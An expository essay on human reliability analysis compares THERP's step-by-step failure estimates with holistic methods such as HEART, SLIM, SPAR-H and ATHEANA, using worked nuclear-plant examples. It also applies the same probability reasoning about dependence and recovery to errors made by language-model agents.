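# Step-by-step versus whole-task estimates of failure in human reliability analysis and language-model agents

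## Human error probabilities and the two ways of estimating them

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the study of how often people fail at safety-critical tasks and what makes failure more or less likely. It grew out of work on nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, became standard in safety assessments of nuclear power plants, and has since spread to oil production, air traffic control and the car industry. Analysts can estimate the probability of failure by dividing a task into small steps, estimating a probability for each and combining the results, or they can judge the task as a whole. The same choice now arises for software agents built on language models, which work through long tasks one action at a time and can make a mistake at any step.

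Engineers need human error probabilities for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of a plant. In a PRA, analysts start from something going wrong, such as a leaking pipe, and trace the sequences of later successes and failures that could end in damage to the reactor core. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) describes each node as a function or activity that either succeeds or fails. For a pump or a relay, engineers can usually work out the failure probability from engineering knowledge alone. When the node is an operator's action, they also need the probability that the operator will fail, and an analyst who leaves it out in effect assumes that the crew never fails.

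Leaving human error out of a plant's risk assessment would be a large omission. *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues, 2001) cites an earlier survey of plant risk assessments in which a single human action sometimes figured in as much as 40% of the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per year. The switchover to recirculation, an action that recurs in pressurized water reactors, accounted for between 1% and 16% of that frequency, averaging 6%.

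### The basic terms in one control-room action

The switchover is a convenient example because it is short and looks ordinary. After a small leak, pumps inject cooling water from a storage tank. Before the tank empties, the crew has to rearrange the valves so that the pumps draw on water that has collected in the building. Bell and Swain (1983) analysed one plant's version in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*. An operator watches a level meter. An alarm sounds when the level reaches six feet, at least an hour and a half after the leak begins. The operator then confirms that one pair of valves is open, opens a second pair, and closes two more pairs.

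The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails at a defined task when called on to do it. Here, it is the probability that the crew does not complete the switchover correctly. HEPs range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1, according to Boring, and typical values for skilled actions are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

In the plant model, a human failure event (HFE) represents a human failure that disables a component, system or function. According to *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014), nuclear analysts normally identify HFEs by asking which equipment matters to safety and then whether people could disable it. An HFE can therefore be broad. For example, the model treats "crew fails to establish recirculation" as one event, although establishing recirculation takes several readings and valve movements on the panel. Some human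 interactions with a plant involve hundreds of subtasks.

A performance-shaping factor is a feature of the situation, such as stress, training or the layout of a panel, that an analyst uses to raise or lower the estimated probability of error. Elsewhere in the same procedure, the plant had marked off four valve controls with coloured tape, so Bell and Swain thought an operator was very unlikely to pick the wrong group. But they allowed for an error on the last control in the row, because a similar switch was right beside it.

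An event tree is a branching diagram of the ways the task can go. In Bell and Swain's trees, each potential error is a fork with success on one limb and failure on the other, and the forks follow the order in which the errors could occur. Every path through the tree ends in success or failure of the task.

Dependence is the degree to which failure or success at one step changes the probability of failure at another. In the switchover, the falling tank level is the operator's cue to move the valves, so an operator who forgets to watch the tank will not move the valves either. Bell and Swain therefore assigned a probability to forgetting to watch the tank, but no separate one to forgetting the valves. They kept separate probabilities for choosing a wrong valve control and for moving it the wrong way, because an operator with the right cue can still make either error.

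Recovery means detecting and correcting an error before it causes the task to fail. At this plant, the written procedure required the crew to recheck the whole section after finishing it, which gave them a chance to find a valve in the wrong position. Bell and Swain left such chances out of their initial trees to save labour, because if a failure is already too improbable to matter without recovery, there is no need to calculate how often the crew would catch the error.

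### Decomposition and holistic estimates

In decomposition, the analyst estimates a task's failure probability by combining separate estimates for its parts. For the switchover, the analyst assigns one probability to misreading the level, another to selecting the wrong control, and so on, adjusting each for conditions in the control room and for how that step relates to the others. The best-known decomposition method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which works at the level of single steps in a sequence of actions. The analyst can make the estimate without having seen a crew fail at the whole switchover, given reasonable figures for reading meters and operating valves and an account of how the steps fit together.

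A holistic estimate is one failure probability for the whole action, without separate probabilities for its subtasks. The analyst, or often a panel of experts, considers what the crew is trying to achieve, how much time they have, what they know and what might mislead them, and then estimates the probability of failure for the switchover as a whole. The analyst can still study the subtasks closely. ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), which Boring and Joe describe as holistic, has nine steps, several of which identify what could go wrong and how a scenario might depart from the expected one. Where records exist, the estimate can also be the share of attempts that failed. Such records mostly do not exist for accidents, which is why Boring finds that HRA so often relies on expert judgment.

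### What multiplication assumes

Decomposition rests on a rule of elementary probability. Take a task with two steps, both of which must succeed, and write S₁ and S₂ for the success of each. The conditional probability P(S₂ | S₁), the probability that the second step succeeds given that the first did, is by definition P(S₁ and S₂) divided by P(S₁). Rearranging gives

P(S₁ and S₂) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁).

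Applying the same definition again for each further step gives the chain rule for a task of n steps:

P(task succeeds) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | all earlier steps succeeded).

The task's failure probability is 1 minus the product of the steps' success probabilities. This result is exact even if the steps share an operator, a misunderstanding or a badly designed panel, provided that each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded.

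An event tree diagrams the same rule. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Event Tree Analysis* makes each branch conditional on the answers at earlier nodes and finds the probability of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the branches leading to it. If pᵢ is the conditional failure probability at step i, the failure paths of a task without recovery add up to p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)p₃ and so on, which equals 1 minus the product of the steps' success probabilities. Recovery adds more paths that end in success, and the analyst sums over those too.

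Independence is the separate claim that success on the earlier steps doesn't change the probability of success on step i, so P(Sᵢ | all earlier steps succeeded) equals P(Sᵢ). An analyst can assume independence without noticing. A table's figure for operating a valve is an average over many people and circumstances. Multiplying several such figures without adjustment treats them as if they came from crews who had just completed the preceding steps of this task.

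The size and direction of the error from assuming independence depend on how the task can fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that the switchover has five steps (the tank and the four pairs of valves) and that each step fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, and so fails about 4.9% of the time. If the failures always occur together, because the only cause is a confused operator who gets all five steps wrong, the task fails 1% of the time. Under any form of dependence, the task's failure probability lies between the largest single-step probability (1%) and the sum of all five (5%), and independence gives a figure close to the top of that range. For a task that needs every step, ignoring failures that tend to occur together therefore makes the estimate too pessimistic, provided the single-step figures are right.

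Recovery reverses this, because the task then fails only if both the original action and the check go wrong, and ignoring the connection between them makes the estimate too optimistic. Suppose a second operator rechecks the valves and overlooks one error in ten. Multiplying 4.9% by 0.1 gives a failure probability of about 0.5%. But if the second operator shares the first operator's mistaken idea of the plant's condition, the recheck might miss half of the errors, raising the probability to about 2.5%. The same holds when a plant model requires several HFEs to occur before the core is damaged. According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, WASH-1400, the first large reactor safety study, already did not treat HFEs as independent.

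The meaning of "dependence" has changed since THERP. Boring and Joe point out that THERP used the word for relations between subtasks within one task, and that analysts were supposed to draw the boundary of the HFE where no such relation remained. Analysts now apply it almost entirely to relations between HFEs, which Boring and Joe call a widespread misapplication.

### From THERP to context-based methods

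Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories presented an early version of THERP in 1962, and he and his colleagues spent the rest of the decade collecting human performance data, mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. WASH-1400 applied the method to reactors in 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out the refined version in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in 1983, which made THERP standard.

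Alternatives soon followed. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission training course by Kelly and Boring (2009), dates SLIM-MAUD to 1984 and HEART to 1986. Both methods can rate an action as a whole. Swain published a simplified version of THERP in 1987. By then the holistic style was an established competitor, and it appealed to analysts partly because it took much less work than a full event tree.

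In the 1990s developers turned to the circumstances that lead competent people into error. ATHEANA (1996, revised in 2000) is the main American example and CREAM (1998) a European one. These methods are usually called "second generation", though Boring shows that people have variously used the term to mean attention to cognition, to context, to errors of commission (wrong actions rather than omissions), or simply a later date. SPAR-H, a 2005 method based on THERP, counts as first or second generation depending on which meaning is used.

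Methods that emphasise context still differ on whether to assess a task in parts or as a whole. ATHEANA works at the level of the scenario or the whole unsafe action. The NRC's more recent method, IDHEAS, which Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) introduced, led to a version called IDHEAS-ECA that divides tasks again, but into kinds of mental work rather than THERP's movements on a panel. The NRC describes it as modelling a human action through five cognitive functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams.

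### The same choice for language-model agents

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let it act repeatedly, with the result of each action fed back into its input. A run, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, and a step is one action or subtask within a run. For example, a run to fix a bug might have four steps: reading the error report, opening a file, changing a line and running the tests.

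To estimate how often a language-model agent fails at a task, a tester can either estimate a failure probability for each step and combine them by the chain rule, or run the agent on the task many times and count the failed runs. Counting is much more practical for agents than for control-room crews, because a tester can usually reset a software task and run it again, while nobody can restage a reactor accident many times with fresh crews. The step-by-step estimate is harder to set up for an agent, because a plant procedure fixes the steps in advance, while an agent chooses its steps as it goes and may take a dozen in one run and forty in the next.

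Dependence and recovery have clear counterparts in language-model agents. Dependence arises if the agent misreads the error report, because the misreading stays in the text it works from, and that alone may cause errors in later steps. If the agent opens the wrong file, it may recover when the tests fail at the end and lead it back to the right one.

Operators and language models fail for different reasons. Operators get tired, work under stress and lose their place in a procedure when interrupted. A model's failures come from gaps in its training, misleading or overlong input, faulty tools and randomness in how it generates text. Even applying human error rates from one setting to another needed a justification. Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the handbook's figures were extrapolated from work outside nuclear plants, and defended them on the ground that the tasks were behaviourally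 similar, with the same kinds of cues, interpretations and responses. An operator closing a valve and a model editing a file have no such similarity, so the handbook's error rates don't apply to agents. The chain rule does apply, along with the need to account for dependence and recovery, because it holds for any sequence of events.

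## The case for multiplying subtask probabilities: THERP

The chain rule requires a failure probability for each step, given that the earlier steps went right. THERP is a procedure for producing those probabilities from interviews, tables and a simple model of dependence. Bell and Swain's guide, a companion to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, lists THERP's activities in order, but analysts return to earlier ones as they learn more about the plant.

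### From a task to an event tree

The analysts who build the plant model supply a list of human actions that affect critical equipment. The human reliability analyst then visits the plant and asks an operator to talk or walk through each action. Bell and Swain say the analyst should keep asking questions until he could do the task himself, or at least fully understands how an operator does it. The interview covers time limits, who does what, the cues that prompt each action and the chances to catch a mistake. It can also add actions to the list, because an action that doesn't directly affect critical equipment may still affect a later action that does.

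In the task analysis, the analyst breaks the task into small units of physical or mental performance and lists them in a table, with the likely errors of omission and commission beside each unit. An action counts as an error only if it could reduce the likelihood of an event the plant needs. The analyst may hold some conditions fixed. For example, a study of how staff carry out a test after maintenance can assume that the supervisor ordered the test. But Bell and Swain warn against assuming that people will always do what they should.

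The analyst then puts the errors on an event tree. Success limbs go to the left and have lower-case letters, and failure limbs go to the right and have capitals. Kelly and Boring teach the notation with a task in which operators must restore signal power (A), restore control power (B), close at least one of two valves (C and D) and activate a pump (E). If the operators forget the pump, a supervisor may activate it (F). The tree has five failure paths: A, aB, abCD, abcEF and abCdEF. In the last path, the operators restored both power supplies, failed to close the first valve and closed the second, but neither they nor the supervisor activated the pump. The first path has only one letter because failing to restore signal power is enough to fail the task.

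Analysts now use these trees less than fault trees, which join failures with AND and OR gates. A fault tree can represent the same logic, but Kelly and Boring find that it shows the sequence of actions poorly and that the older trees capture recovery well.

### Probabilities for single steps

The handbook has 27 tables, which cover errors of omission and commission, diagnosis, performance-shaping factors and recovery, among other things. For each error on the tree, the analyst takes the nominal HEP from the table entry that fits best. An entry fits well if the operator has to do the same kind of thing, even if the equipment is quite different. Kelly and Boring call THERP something of a hybrid because the analyst matches each subtask as a whole to a described one before adjusting the figure. The analyst still has to judge overall likeness, but only for a single step. Kelly and Boring also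 warn that analysts often misapply THERP by looking up one figure for the whole task and never modeling the subtasks.

Each entry has an error factor that expresses its uncertainty. Dividing and multiplying the median by the error factor gives the range, so an HEP with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 5 ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005. Analysts treat the ends as the 5th and 95th percentiles. Bell and Swain stress that the ranges rest on judgment and are not statistical confidence limits.

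The nominal figures apply when the plant is running normally, the staff are qualified and have at least six months in their posts, nobody is wearing protective clothing, and stress is at the level where people perform best. When conditions differ, the analyst adjusts the figure. In Kelly and Boring's summary, the analyst accounts for stress, type of task and experience by multiplying the figure by 1, 2, 4, 5 or 10, which gives the basic HEP. Other conditions move the estimate within its range. Very poor labelling pushes it towards the upper end, and a particularly good system for tagging equipment might lower it. Some factors affect every error in the task, while others affect only one type of error wherever it occurs.

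### The five levels of dependence

The basic HEP still treats each step in isolation. To turn it into a conditional HEP, the analyst considers how the outcome of one step affects the next. Kelly and Boring distinguish direct from indirect dependence. In direct dependence, the outcome itself changes the next step, as when a failure causes extreme anxiety or makes the next task harder. In indirect dependence, a performance-shaping factor changes the relationship between the steps. Stressed operators might defer to the shift supervisor when they would normally decide for themselves. Stress that only raises the HEP of each step doesn't count as dependence, because the basic HEPs already account for it.

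THERP defines five levels of dependence between an error and a later one. In the equations below, p is the basic probability of the later error.

| Level | Probability of the later error, given the earlier one | For p = 0.003 | For p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.053 | 0.145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.145 | 0.229 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
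| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The equations have a common form, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out. Each is a weighted average of p and 1, the values for zero and complete dependence:

P(later error | earlier error) = w + (1 − w)p,

where the weight w is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. If p is small, the result depends almost entirely on w. Even low dependence raises an HEP of 0.003 to 0.053, which is nearly eighteen times as high, and an HEP of 0.0003 would end up at almost the same value.

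When a task needs every step, it fails at the first error, so the probability of a second error doesn't matter. The dependence equations matter when a second action could make up for failure of the first. In Kelly and Boring's valve example, the operators fail to close the first valve with probability 0.01. If they miss the first, they miss the second with probability 0.5, which is about what high dependence would give, so the probability of missing both is 0.005. If the two errors were independent and each had probability 0.01, the probability of missing both would be 0.0001.

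Bell and Swain insist that the analyst choose the level of dependence by judging the particular situation. SPAR-H, a later method based on THERP, keeps the equations but has the analyst answer set questions about whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions are close in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether the crew receives new cues in between. The analyst assigns complete dependence when the same crew acts again at once in the same place, and low dependence when a different crew acts much later. For a series of checkers, the worksheet that Kelly and Boring reproduce sets a minimum of moderate dependence for the third error and high dependence for the fourth, so that an analyst cannot make a failure look arbitrarily rare by adding more checkers.

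THERP's equations cover only positive dependence, in which one error makes another more likely. An error can also make another less likely, for example when it sets off an alarm and the operator then takes more care. For such cases, Bell and Swain tell the analyst to find another basis for the estimate.

The weights are the weakest part of the model. According to Yang and Park, Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from an experiment in which student operators raised a simulated reactor's power from 2% to 50%. For each of eight pairs of actions, they took the trials in which the first action failed, found how often the second failed too, and solved the equation for w. The estimates ranged from about 20%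 to 100%, all above THERP's values for low and moderate dependence (5% and 14.3%).

These results are preliminary and probably overstate dependence. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. Yang and Park also set p at 0.001 for every second action, although the students failed the first actions in 6% to 33% of trials. If the students' basic error rates on the second actions were anywhere near that high, many failures that the calculation attributes to dependence would have happened anyway.

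### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a task has three steps, all required, and that after adjustment for conditions their HEPs are 0.003, 0.01 and 0.003. These figures are invented for illustration. If success on one step doesn't change the chances on the next, the tree has three failure paths:

- A: 0.003
- aB: 0.997 × 0.01 = 0.00997
- abC: 0.997 × 0.99 × 0.003 = 0.00296

The probabilities of the failure paths add up to 0.0159, or about one failure in 63 attempts. Multiplying the three success probabilities and subtracting the product from 1 gives the same answer. Adding the three HEPs gives 0.016, which is close enough for most purposes when the probabilities are small.

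Now suppose a second person checks the finished work and misses 10% of errors. If the checker is independent of the operator, the probability of an uncorrected failure is 0.0159 × 0.1, or 0.0016. With moderate dependence, the checker misses (1 + 6 × 0.1)/7 of the errors, or 22.9%, and the failure probability is 0.0036. High dependence gives 0.0088. With complete dependence, the checker catches no errors and the probability stays at 0.0159. The estimate thus varies by a factor of ten depending on the level of dependence the analyst assumes, even though every step's HEP stays the same.

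Bell and Swain recommend a sensitivity analysis where the result could matter. The analyst changes one value or assumption at a time and recalculates. In this example, halving the second step's HEP from 0.01 to 0.005 lowers the failure probability before checking from 0.0159 to 0.0110. Halving the first step's HEP lowers it only to 0.0145.

### Why defenders prefer small steps

A particular accident may never have happened at any plant, but people in many industries read meters, set switches and close valves every day, so analysts can collect data on how often they make mistakes. Kelly and Boring trace THERP's figures to reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, supplemented by expert estimates. Bell and Swain regarded the tables as provisional and told analysts to replace any figure when they found better data. At the time, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was planning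 a data bank, and researchers were already collecting error rates from realistic simulator exercises.

This argument was stronger as a plan than as a description of the handbook, because most of the handbook's figures came from outside nuclear plants and Bell and Swain conceded that nobody had strictly validated its models. Even so, step-level data are much easier to gather than data on whole accidents. In about fifteen trials, the students Yang and Park tested made enough errors on individual steps to count. Their simulator was simplified, though, and professional operators rarely made errors on it, so figures for skilled crews would take far more trials.

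Defenders also value being able to check each number. At the end, the human reliability analyst gives the plant modellers the event tree, the task table and a list of assumptions, and they review them together. A reviewer who doubts the 0.0159 in the example can see that the second step contributes almost two-thirds of it, look up the table entry for that step, question an adjustment and recalculate. An expert panel that rates the whole action can explain its reasons, but a reviewer cannot change one of them and recalculate the panel's figure. However, this kind of checking is better at exposing doubtful numbers than missing ones, because an error that the analyst never thought of has no branch on the tree. Analysts may also divide the same task differently, as teams did in a European benchmark exercise in the 1980s.

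A third argument is that each recovery applies to a particular error. Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events*, observe that since THERP, analysts have gradually moved recovery to the level of the whole HFE, where they can lose track of which errors the crew could catch. Suppose the checker in the three-step example is replaced with an alarm that responds only to an error on the second step, and the crew overlooks it 10% of the time. The alarm cuts the second step's contribution by nine-tenths and leaves the other two almost unchanged, so the task fails with probability 0.0070. An analyst who applied the alarm to the whole task would multiply 0.0159 by 0.1 and get 0.0016, less than a quarter of the correct figure.

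Step-by-step analysis appeals to designers because it shows them what to fix. The second stated purpose of the handbook from Sandia National Laboratories was to help readers recognise equipment and procedures that make errors likely. An engineer who knows only that the whole task fails 1.6% of the time can see that something needs attention, but not what. If the analysis traces most of those failures to one valve control, the engineer can move or relabel it. Boring and colleagues add that some industries want HRA without a full plant risk model. US petroleum companies face few requirements to produce one, so their analysts have no ready-made list of HFEs and have to start from the tasks.

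Boring and colleagues conclude that the task, not the HFE, should be the fundamental unit of HRA. They argue that human error always occurs at the task level, and that an HFE is a poor place to look for the cause because it is a grouping defined by its effect on hardware. They also need task-level analysis for their work on dynamic HRA, in which a computer simulates the operators and the plant together and the HEP changes with the plant's condition. Such a simulation has to proceed one task at a time because what the operators do next depends on what the plant has just done.

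Their demonstration does not settle how to derive an HFE's HEP from the HEPs of its tasks. They simulated a plant losing its outside power supply and then its diesel generators, treated each loss as an HFE with about 25 procedure steps, and calculated an HEP for every step. To get one figure for each HFE, they tried the highest, the median and the mean of the step HEPs. For the loss of outside power, all three were about 0.0028.

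That is the probability of failing one typical step. If the crew needs all 25 steps, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the crew fails with probability 0.067, about 24 times as high. The lower figure would be right if the errors always occurred together, or if the crew caught nearly all of them. Boring and colleagues present their formulas as a first attempt and call for alternatives. They also report that the available corrections for dependence inflate the result when analysts apply them to so many small steps. Their case for looking at tasks is therefore stronger for finding and fixing errors than for producing a single probability for the plant model.

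### Diagnosis and unplanned actions

THERP works best when a crew understands what is happening and is carrying out the right procedure. The main objection to it is that these conditions often don't hold in serious accidents. A crew that mistakes one fault for another may perform every step of the wrong procedure perfectly, and a tree built from the correct procedure would count each of those steps as a success.

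Bell and Swain acknowledged that most of the HEPs in the tables concern rule-based actions. They had relatively little information on errors of interpretation and decision-making, though they thought such errors could affect risk considerably. The method also gives little attention to actions that no procedure calls for. An analyst may predict that an operator could choose the wrong switch on a crowded panel, but will not usually predict which switch, or what moving it would do to the plant.

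ATHEANA is based on a stronger version of the objection. According to Kelly and Boring, its developers assume that highly trained staff with detailed procedures usually fail because they are in an unfamiliar situation that their training and procedures don't fit, and that such failures "do not usually occur randomly" or through simple slips such as missing a step. If this is right, more accurate error rates for reading meters and closing valves would do little to improve an estimate of accident risk, because the risk comes mostly from situations where those rates don't apply. Boring and Joe cite a similar criticism from Sträter and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that methods of THERP's generation had been ineffective in predicting accidents like Three Mile Island, where wrong actions by the operators played a large part.

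One reply is that the event tree can include diagnosis too. The 1983 handbook included new models for estimating the probability of correct diagnosis, and an exercise in Kelly and Boring's course shows how an analyst can treat diagnosis almost like an ordinary step. In the exercise, high-pressure reactor coolant breaks into a low-pressure system and leaks outside the containment building. The crew has diagnosed the leak correctly if it switches from the general reactor-trip procedure to the procedure for this kind of leak, and its cue is a radiation alarm in the auxiliary building. Students draw an event tree for the operator's failure to switch procedures. Failure to close the valves that isolate the leak is a separate human failure event (HFE) with its own tree, in which the supervisor reads out the procedure, the operator acts on it, and the analyst assumes moderate dependence between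 them.

The reply is convincing for this accident because someone foresaw it, installed an alarm and wrote a procedure. It is less convincing if the alarm is faulty, or if two faults together produce readings that suggest a third. The analyst then has to imagine the misleading situation before drawing the tree, and THERP's tables don't help with that.

Boring and Joe offer a different defence, arguing that starting from tasks should uncover more wrong actions than starting from equipment. An analyst who starts with a component usually reads through the procedure for steps that people might skip. This works well for finding omissions but seldom reveals actions the crew might take that are not in the procedure. An analyst who starts with the work begins by looking for every opportunity for error and then decides which ones matter to safety.

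Their main example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. They cite reports that drilling continued despite known damage to a seal in the blowout preventer, the device meant to close off the well in an emergency. They also cite reports that managers, who were about five weeks behind schedule, chose to control the well's pressure with seawater instead of the usual heavy drilling mud. An analysis that starts from the equipment could easily miss both decisions. A task analysis limited to the drilling procedure would also miss them, so the defence holds only if analysts extend the task analysis to maintenance and management.

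Boring and Joe also acknowledge that there is still no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of wrong actions other than slips and lapses. THERP can estimate how often an operator will turn the wrong knob by accident, but it has no comparable figure for an operator who turns it deliberately because he has misunderstood the plant's state.

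## The case for rating a whole action at once

An operator who misunderstands the plant may go wrong at several steps because of that one misunderstanding. This is the main argument for starting from the crew's circumstances instead of the steps. The best-known methods that can assign one probability to a whole action are HEART, SLIM, SPAR-H and ATHEANA, and each has a procedure for deriving that probability from the circumstances.

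### Splitting the task and splitting the context

An analyst using THERP divides the task into subtasks. In most holistic methods, analysts leave the task whole and divide the context (the conditions the crew works under) into factors such as time pressure, training and the quality of the procedures. They judge each factor separately and combine the judgments into one probability for the whole action.

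*SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) combined the Success Likelihood Index Method with a computer program called Multi-Attribute Utility Decomposition (MAUD). Despite the word "decomposition" in its name, the program breaks down the experts' opinion of the conditions and doesn't require them to list the steps of the task.

Subtasks are events that happen one after another, so the chain rule determines how to combine their probabilities. Factors such as poor training and little time are not events, and no law of probability determines how much worse a crew will do when both are present. The designers of each method therefore had to choose a formula, and they chose different ones.

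In absolute probability judgement, experts estimate the human error probability (HEP) directly, without dividing the task into steps or the context into separate factors. In THERP, the analyst divides both, assigning an HEP to each step and adjusting it for stress and other conditions.

Whether a method is "holistic" often depends more on how analysts use it than on the method itself. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) finds that the SLIM documents let the judges decide whether a "task" is a single action or several actions that serve one function. An analyst could apply SLIM or HEART to every step and combine the results on an event tree.

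### HEART: a generic task and a list of conditions

In the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), the analyst starts by picking the closest match from nine generic tasks, each with a basic HEP. *Human Reliability Analysis Methods Selection Guidance for NASA* (Chandler, Chang and colleagues, 2006) lists the values, which run from 0.00002, for responding to a command when an automated system correctly interprets the plant's state, to 0.55, for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed. The closest match for the switchover to recirculation is probably moving a system to a new state by following procedures, with some checking, which has an HEP of 0.003.

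The basic values assume perfect conditions. HEART therefore has a list of 38 error-producing conditions, almost all with a maximum effect on the HEP. Unfamiliarity can multiply it by 17, a shortage of time by 11, inexperience by 3 and the operator's age by only 1.02. The analyst decides what proportion of the maximum applies, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the basic HEP by

(effect − 1) × proportion + 1.

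If the proportion is 0, the multiplier is 1 and the condition makes no difference. Suppose the operator in the switchover is fairly inexperienced, and the analyst sets the proportion at 0.4. The multiplier is (3 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 1.8, and the HEP rises from 0.003 to 0.0054. If several conditions apply, the analyst multiplies the HEP by the multiplier for each one.

The analyst never adds up steps or draws recovery branches. Chandler and colleagues point out that the definitions of the generic tasks already include dependence and recovery. The 0.003 is for a task "with some checking", so an analyst who gave extra credit for ordinary checking would count it twice.

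The Energy Institute's *Guidance on quantified human reliability analysis (QHRA)* (2012) works through a longer example. At a fuel depot, one worker fills railcars from a gantry and another, the shunter, moves them. The shunter cannot see the loading arms and relies on a radio message that they are clear. The analyst wants the probability that the shunter moves the railcars while an arm is still inside one. The closest generic task is a familiar, highly practised routine with an HEP of 0.0004, and the analyst selects four conditions:

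| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to detect and correct an error | 11 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Need to pass on specific knowledge without loss | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Incentive to use a more dangerous procedure | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Other people set the pace of work | 1.06 | 0.8 | 1.048 |

Together the conditions multiply the basic HEP by about 35, giving 0.014, which the guidance rounds to 0.01. Nearly all of the increase comes from the first two rows.

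The second row also shows a weakness of fixed lists. The analyst was worried about the radio messages, but HEART has no condition for poor communication between two people, so he used the nearest one. The Energy Institute warns that analysts may select the factors a method offers and leave out important ones it doesn't cover.

### SLIM: rating factors against known tasks

SLIM has no fixed list of factors. A panel that ideally includes operators, supervisors, engineers and human factors specialists chooses the factors that matter for a group of similar tasks. The judges give each factor a weight for its importance and rate how good the conditions are for each task. The success likelihood index (SLI) is the weighted sum of the ratings:

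SLI = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judges of the switchover give the available time a weight of 0.4 and rate it 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the tank drains slowly. Training, procedures and panel layout share the remaining weight of 0.6, and the judges rate each of them 0.3. The index is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5.

An index of 0.5 is not a probability. It only says that the switchover is likelier to succeed than a task with a lower index. To convert it, the judges also rate at least two tasks whose HEPs they know and put a line through them:

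log HEP = a × SLI + b.

If one known task has an index of 0.3 and an HEP of 0.01, and the other has an index of 0.7 and an HEP of 0.0001, then a is −5 and b is −0.5 (using base-10 logarithms). The switchover's HEP is 0.001, halfway between the HEPs of the two known tasks on the logarithmic scale.

Both the NRC and Chandler and colleagues give the equation with the logarithm of the success probability instead. With the same two known tasks and the same index, that version gives the switchover an HEP of 0.0051, five times as high, even though both lines pass through both known tasks.

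SLIM's developers cited a 1965 study of maintenance tasks to support the logarithmic form. The NRC quotes their view that the method does not depend on this form being correct, as long as the index and the HEP are consistently related. That is a fair defence of using SLIM to rank tasks, but a weaker one of the HEPs, which depend directly on the curve used.

The developers also tried to limit the biases of group judgment. The judges give their ratings separately before they discuss them, derive the weights from paired comparisons, and answer questions meant to show whether two factors overlap. The NRC considers this arguably better than asking experts for an HEP directly, because it makes them think about how the factors are related. But it says nobody knows how much this improves the result.

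### SPAR-H: diagnosis and action

In SPAR-H, the analyst starts from an HFE already defined in the plant model and decides whether it involves diagnosis, action or both. The generic error rate is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst adjusts each rate that applies for eight performance-shaping factors, such as available time and stress, and adds the results if the HFE involves both. If the conditions raise the diagnosis rate fivefold and the action rate twofold, the HEP is 0.05 + 0.002 = 0.052.

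SPAR-H splits the task, but only into these two parts. The single action rate would cover all the valve movements in the switchover, however many there were.

The NRC finds SPAR-H simple to use and its results easy to trace. However, its factors may be too coarse for detailed analysis, and the calculation treats them as independent even though the method's documentation discusses at length how they interact. SPAR-H's developers recommend other methods when a study needs a realistic analysis of why a crew might misdiagnose an event.

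### ATHEANA: expert estimates for a described scenario

ATHEANA's developers expect crews to fail mainly in misleading situations, so analysts describe such a situation before anyone estimates a probability. The developers call the situation an error-forcing context and the crew's mistake an unsafe action. Analysts look for ways the real event could differ from the standard scenario in the plant model, and for reasons a crew might then fail to notice what is happening, misinterpret it, plan the wrong response or carry out the response badly.

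Unlike factors, contexts are events with probabilities of their own, so probability theory does say how to combine them:

P(unsafe action) = P(C₁) × P(unsafe action | C₁) + P(C₂) × P(unsafe action | C₂) + …,

where the contexts C₁, C₂ and so on cover all the possibilities without overlapping. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the tank's level meter reads falsely high in 1% of leaks. The crew then fails to make the switchover half the time, but with a sound meter it fails only once in 1,000 times. The overall HEP is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.006. More than four-fifths of the failures come from the 1% of leaks with a faulty meter, and an analyst who only considered the standard scenario would get 0.001.

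Experts, typically operators and trainers who know the plant, estimate the probability of failure in each context. *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees* (Jain, 2004) describes a session in which a facilitator asks the experts what experience and information they have that bears on the probability, rather than simply asking for their opinions about it. The group then combines this evidence into a probability distribution that everyone accepts.

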